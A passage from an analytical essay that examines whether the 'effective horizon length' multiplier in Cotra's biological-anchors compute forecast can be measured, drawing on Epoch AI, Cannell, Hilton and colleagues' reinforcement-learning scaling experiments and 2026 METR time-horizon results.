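Moving the horizon from one end of the medium band to the other changes the compute estimate a thousandfold. The anchor is therefore useful only if researchers can judge a task's horizon before they train a model on it, and critics have doubted that they can ever since the draft came out.

### Data or time

One reader of the draft pointed out that Cotra defines effective horizon length as an amount of data, states it in subjective seconds, and then treats it in her formula as subjective seconds per data point. The units work out because the seconds and data points cancel, leaving FLOP. Cotra can switch between data and time because a subjective second is an amount of data.

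The reader also saw a leap of faith in the conversion, because it assumes that a model's intake of data can be matched to a person's. The match is fairly natural for text, but a person takes in far more information from a second of film than from a second of reading, and both count as one subjective second. The formula multiplies by how long the network runs, regardless of how many bits it receives, so an hour of film requires the same compute as an hour of reading.

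The definition refers to small changes in the model, which makes sense for gradient descent because it works by making such changes. The problem is how much the definition covers. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) describes Cotra's effective horizon as a quantity that scales linearly with training data requirements and includes the effects of sparse rewards and noise as well as delay. On that reading, doubling the effective horizon doubles the data requirement by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can, however, test whether knowing how long a task's feedback takes is enough to infer the multiplier.

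### Measurement and training method

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post from Epoch AI, examines the hypothesis that the compute needed to learn a task equals the task's horizon length times some power of the model's size, with the same power for every task. The post tentatively concludes that nobody can apply this hypothesis well enough to forecast the compute needed for transformative AI.

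A researcher could try to measure a horizon by training models of many sizes on the task and fitting a scaling law. Published exponents vary widely, and a commenter on the post put the plausible range at roughly 0.3 to 1.6. Even for language, the best-studied case, expert teams got the exponent wrong before Chinchilla. Measuring the horizon for a job that no model has yet learned would be harder.

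The alternative is to estimate the horizon length from the task's feedback loops, which probably gives too high an answer. Somebody learning to run a company gets many useful lessons long before the company's results appear, which takes months or years. But nobody knows how to divide the job into these shorter lessons, or how much each one contributes.

The post's other objection is that developers need not train a model directly on the long task. They can train it on something else first and rely on transfer, or use a curriculum that starts with easy versions of the task and moves to harder ones. Language models already learn in phases. Pretraining, which teaches next-word prediction, has a horizon of one token, while later training on people's ratings arguably has a longer one. The post suggests estimating the compute for each phase from its own horizon, though this was untested.

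With Cotra's central values, a brain-sized network that learned from 6.5e14 data points of one subjective second each would need 6.5e30 FLOP. An episode of 8.8 hours takes as much compute as 32,000 of those data points. If the developers added a billion such episodes in a later phase, the total would rise by only 5%, and it would take about 20 billion to double it. The medium anchor's figure is much larger because it assumes that all 6.5e14 data points last for hours. The compute needed therefore depends more on how many long episodes a pretrained model needs than on how long the episodes are.

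The number could be large because, as AI Futures Project points out, neural networks still need far more examples than people do. Developers can supply a billion short problems, but they cannot easily supply a billion video games that take ten hours each, partly because that many games do not exist. If a pretrained model still needed that much practice at each long task, transfer would not reduce training much.

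The Epoch AI post finds the theoretical evidence for the hypothesis weakly positive and the experiments inconclusive. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, longer horizons make estimates of the gradient noisier, and averaging out the noise takes proportionally more samples. In the comments, the Epoch AI researcher accepts Cotra's approach of spreading probability over short, medium and long horizons, and doubts that trying to improve on it would be worth the effort. But the researcher would lean towards shorter horizons, because developers have so far turned many long tasks into short learning problems. That is a reason to move some weight from the medium anchor to the short one.

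### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and deep learning, doubted that the multiplier exists. He argued that if horizon length mattered, machine learning papers would discuss it and scaling-law studies would include it. He considered two things a defender might mean by it. The first was sparse reward, but brains and advanced networks avoid that problem by learning from denser signals, such as predictions of their own input. The second was meta-learning, but developers can leave that out if it lengthens the horizon, and Cannell thought most of them did.

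Cannell also argued from what networks could already do. Vision networks predict activity in the primate visual cortex, and language models do the same for the brain's language areas. He estimated that vision takes about a tenth of most brains' compute. Since the cortex is also uniform, he expected similar techniques to work for the rest of the brain.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the horizon constant was not arbitrary and that an appeal to what papers would have contained did not persuade him. He thought Cannell needed to apply Cotra's method to a bee or a raven, with a medium horizon, one data point per parameter and ten times as many parameters as the animal has synapses. He said the method would be wrong if it predicted an equally impressive AI in about 2030 when developers already had one. Kokotajlo was not convinced that they did. He found vision a better example and asked to see the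 calculation. Cannell responded by adding a summary of the evidence on vision and language to his article.

Evidence from vision and language cannot settle the dispute, though, because both have short horizons. A network that labels photographs can get immediate feedback on each label, so Cotra's formula also predicts that vision should take little compute to train. Scaling laws for language have the same limitation. Every model in them learns from next-token prediction, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of horizon length. Cannell's point about meta-learning has better support, since Cotra herself stopped treating meta-learning as a requirement for the first transformative models.

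### The handwritten-digit experiment

Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI measured scaling laws in reinforcement learning, where horizons do vary. They trained networks on several simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a task built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digits. In an earlier comparison of images and language, the factor was only about 20. Multipliers in the thousands therefore exist, contrary to what Cannell's argument suggests, but Dota 2 differs from digit labelling in much more than its horizon.

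To isolate the effect of the horizon, h, the team varied it within the digit task by changing the discount rate. At each step the network sees a random digit, guesses which it is, and immediately receives a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. At h = 1, the training algorithm credits a guess only with its own reward. At h = 256, the longest setting, it also credits the guess with a long run of later rewards. Since each digit is random, the guess has no influence on those later rewards, so a longer horizon only makes it harder to tell which guesses deserved the credit.

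The paper derives what should happen. The variance of the gradient is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is noise inherent in the task and Π is noise from crediting the wrong guesses. Neither depends on h. At h = 1 the bracket is zero and only the task's own noise remains. At large h the bracket is close to h. Training can compensate for a doubling of the variance by averaging over twice as many samples, so the number of samples needed should be a fixed part plus a part proportional to h.

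The team checked this on networks from 1/64 to eight times the default size, counting how many guesses each needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts closely followed the prediction, though less well for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, the count even fell as h rose, which the team attributes to imperfect training settings.

An invented example shows how this differs from simple proportionality. Suppose a task needs a million samples regardless of the horizon, plus 10,000 for each unit of h. The last column shows how many samples someone would predict by measuring the requirement at h = 1 and multiplying it by h.

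| Horizon h | Samples needed | Predicted by proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 10.1 million |
| 100 | 2 million | 101 million |
| 1,000 | 11 million | 1.01 billion |
| 10,000 | 101 million | 10.1 billion |

When the horizon is short, lengthening it barely changes the number of samples needed. By the bottom of the table, a tenfold longer horizon needs about nine times as many samples, which is nearly proportional, but the prediction is still a hundred times too high. Cotra's formula could overestimate in the same way, since its data requirements come from existing models, many of which have short horizons. The size of the error would depend on how large the fixed part of the sample requirement is for real tasks. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether there are realistic tasks for which that part is negligible.

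The experiment also leaves out sparse rewards, which could push the estimate the other way. Its network receives a reward for every correct guess, however long the horizon. But Cotra's coffee-making model gets no reward until the end, and it learns nothing from trying if it never succeeds by accident. The paper's analysis doesn't cover this problem, or the exploration or curriculum that a model might need to overcome it. Such problems could change the exponent as well as the multiplier, so training requirements might grow faster than the horizon.

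The team warns against relying on its exact numbers. It took measurements at different points in single training runs instead of running a separate experiment for each compute budget, some of the larger networks were undertrained at long horizons, and learning curves in reinforcement learning are noisy. Across its environments, the best model size grew as compute to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, which in Cotra's terms is an α from 1.5 down to 0.25. For a model 100,000 times larger than those already measured, the two extremes give data requirements that differ by a factor of almost two million, far more than the width of the medium band.

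### Day-long tasks and 1e27 FLOP

By late 2026, models trained with far less compute than the medium anchor requires could complete software tasks that take a person a day or more. METR calls this task length a model's time horizon, but it doesn't directly measure the horizon on which the model learned.

In March 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she explains that she had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and that within two months this looked much too conservative. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks.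 METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

The training runs behind such models use far less than 3e34 FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion calculations, or 1e27 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Algorithms have improved since 2020, so each operation now achieves more. Cotra expected a gain of about eightfold over six years for the medium anchor and fourfold for the short one. If algorithms have instead improved threefold a year, the rate in John Crox's 2025 assessment, the gain over six years is about 730-fold. The table shows how many times larger the run would have to be to meet each requirement.

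| Requirement with 2020 methods | Shortfall at Cotra's rate | Shortfall at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3e31 (short-horizon median) | 7,500 | 40 |
| 8e32 (17-minute horizon, K = 200) | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| 3e34 (medium-horizon median) | 4 million | 40,000 |

For a brain-sized network, 1e27 FLOP would cover only about three million lessons of 8.8 hours each. The faster rate of algorithmic progress raises that to the equivalent of two billion, but Cotra's formula requires at least 8e13. Models therefore reached day-long software tasks without meeting the anchor's training requirement. Perhaps a much smaller network is enough for such tasks, or a model needs far fewer long lessons than the formula assumes. Performance figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

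They also don't show that short-horizon training was enough. At three or four words per subjective second, the medium band begins at 3,000 to 4,000 words. If a model writes 5,000 words of reasoning and code before an automatic test scores the result, it is learning at a medium horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with driving progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check solutions. Some of that training may well fall inside Cotra's medium band.

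If so, the long-horizon phase has taken little compute so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's results from early 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. That is consistent with the calculation in which a billion long episodes add 5% to the compute used for pretraining, and it doesn't rule out the long-horizon phase needing a large amount of compute later.

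A model can also complete a task much longer than any it practised. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a model writing a set of tests for a large program, running them, fixing what fails and repeating. The tests catch most mistakes, so the model can keep going for a long time. For software that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, the post estimated that public models already had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years in March 2026. Its author also suspects that skills learned on smaller tasks may transfer fairly easily to larger ones. This is good evidence, at least in software, for Karnofsky's idea that long work can break into short steps.

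Outside such tasks, the horizons are much shorter. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

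Human working time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take two. A model could therefore improve its time horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human timings as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3, but would hardly affect the doubling time. Even a model's place on METR's own scale is therefore too uncertain to use as a stand-in for H.

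The tasks that models still do badly give the horizon hypothesis mixed support. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. That fits Cotra's argument, since it can take a long time to learn whether a research idea was good. But the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is hard because nobody has a reliable answer key, not because the consequences take a long time to play out. Cotra's definition can cover both cases because it includes unclear feedback as well as slow feedback, but only slow feedback corresponds to the minutes, hours and days that separate her anchors.
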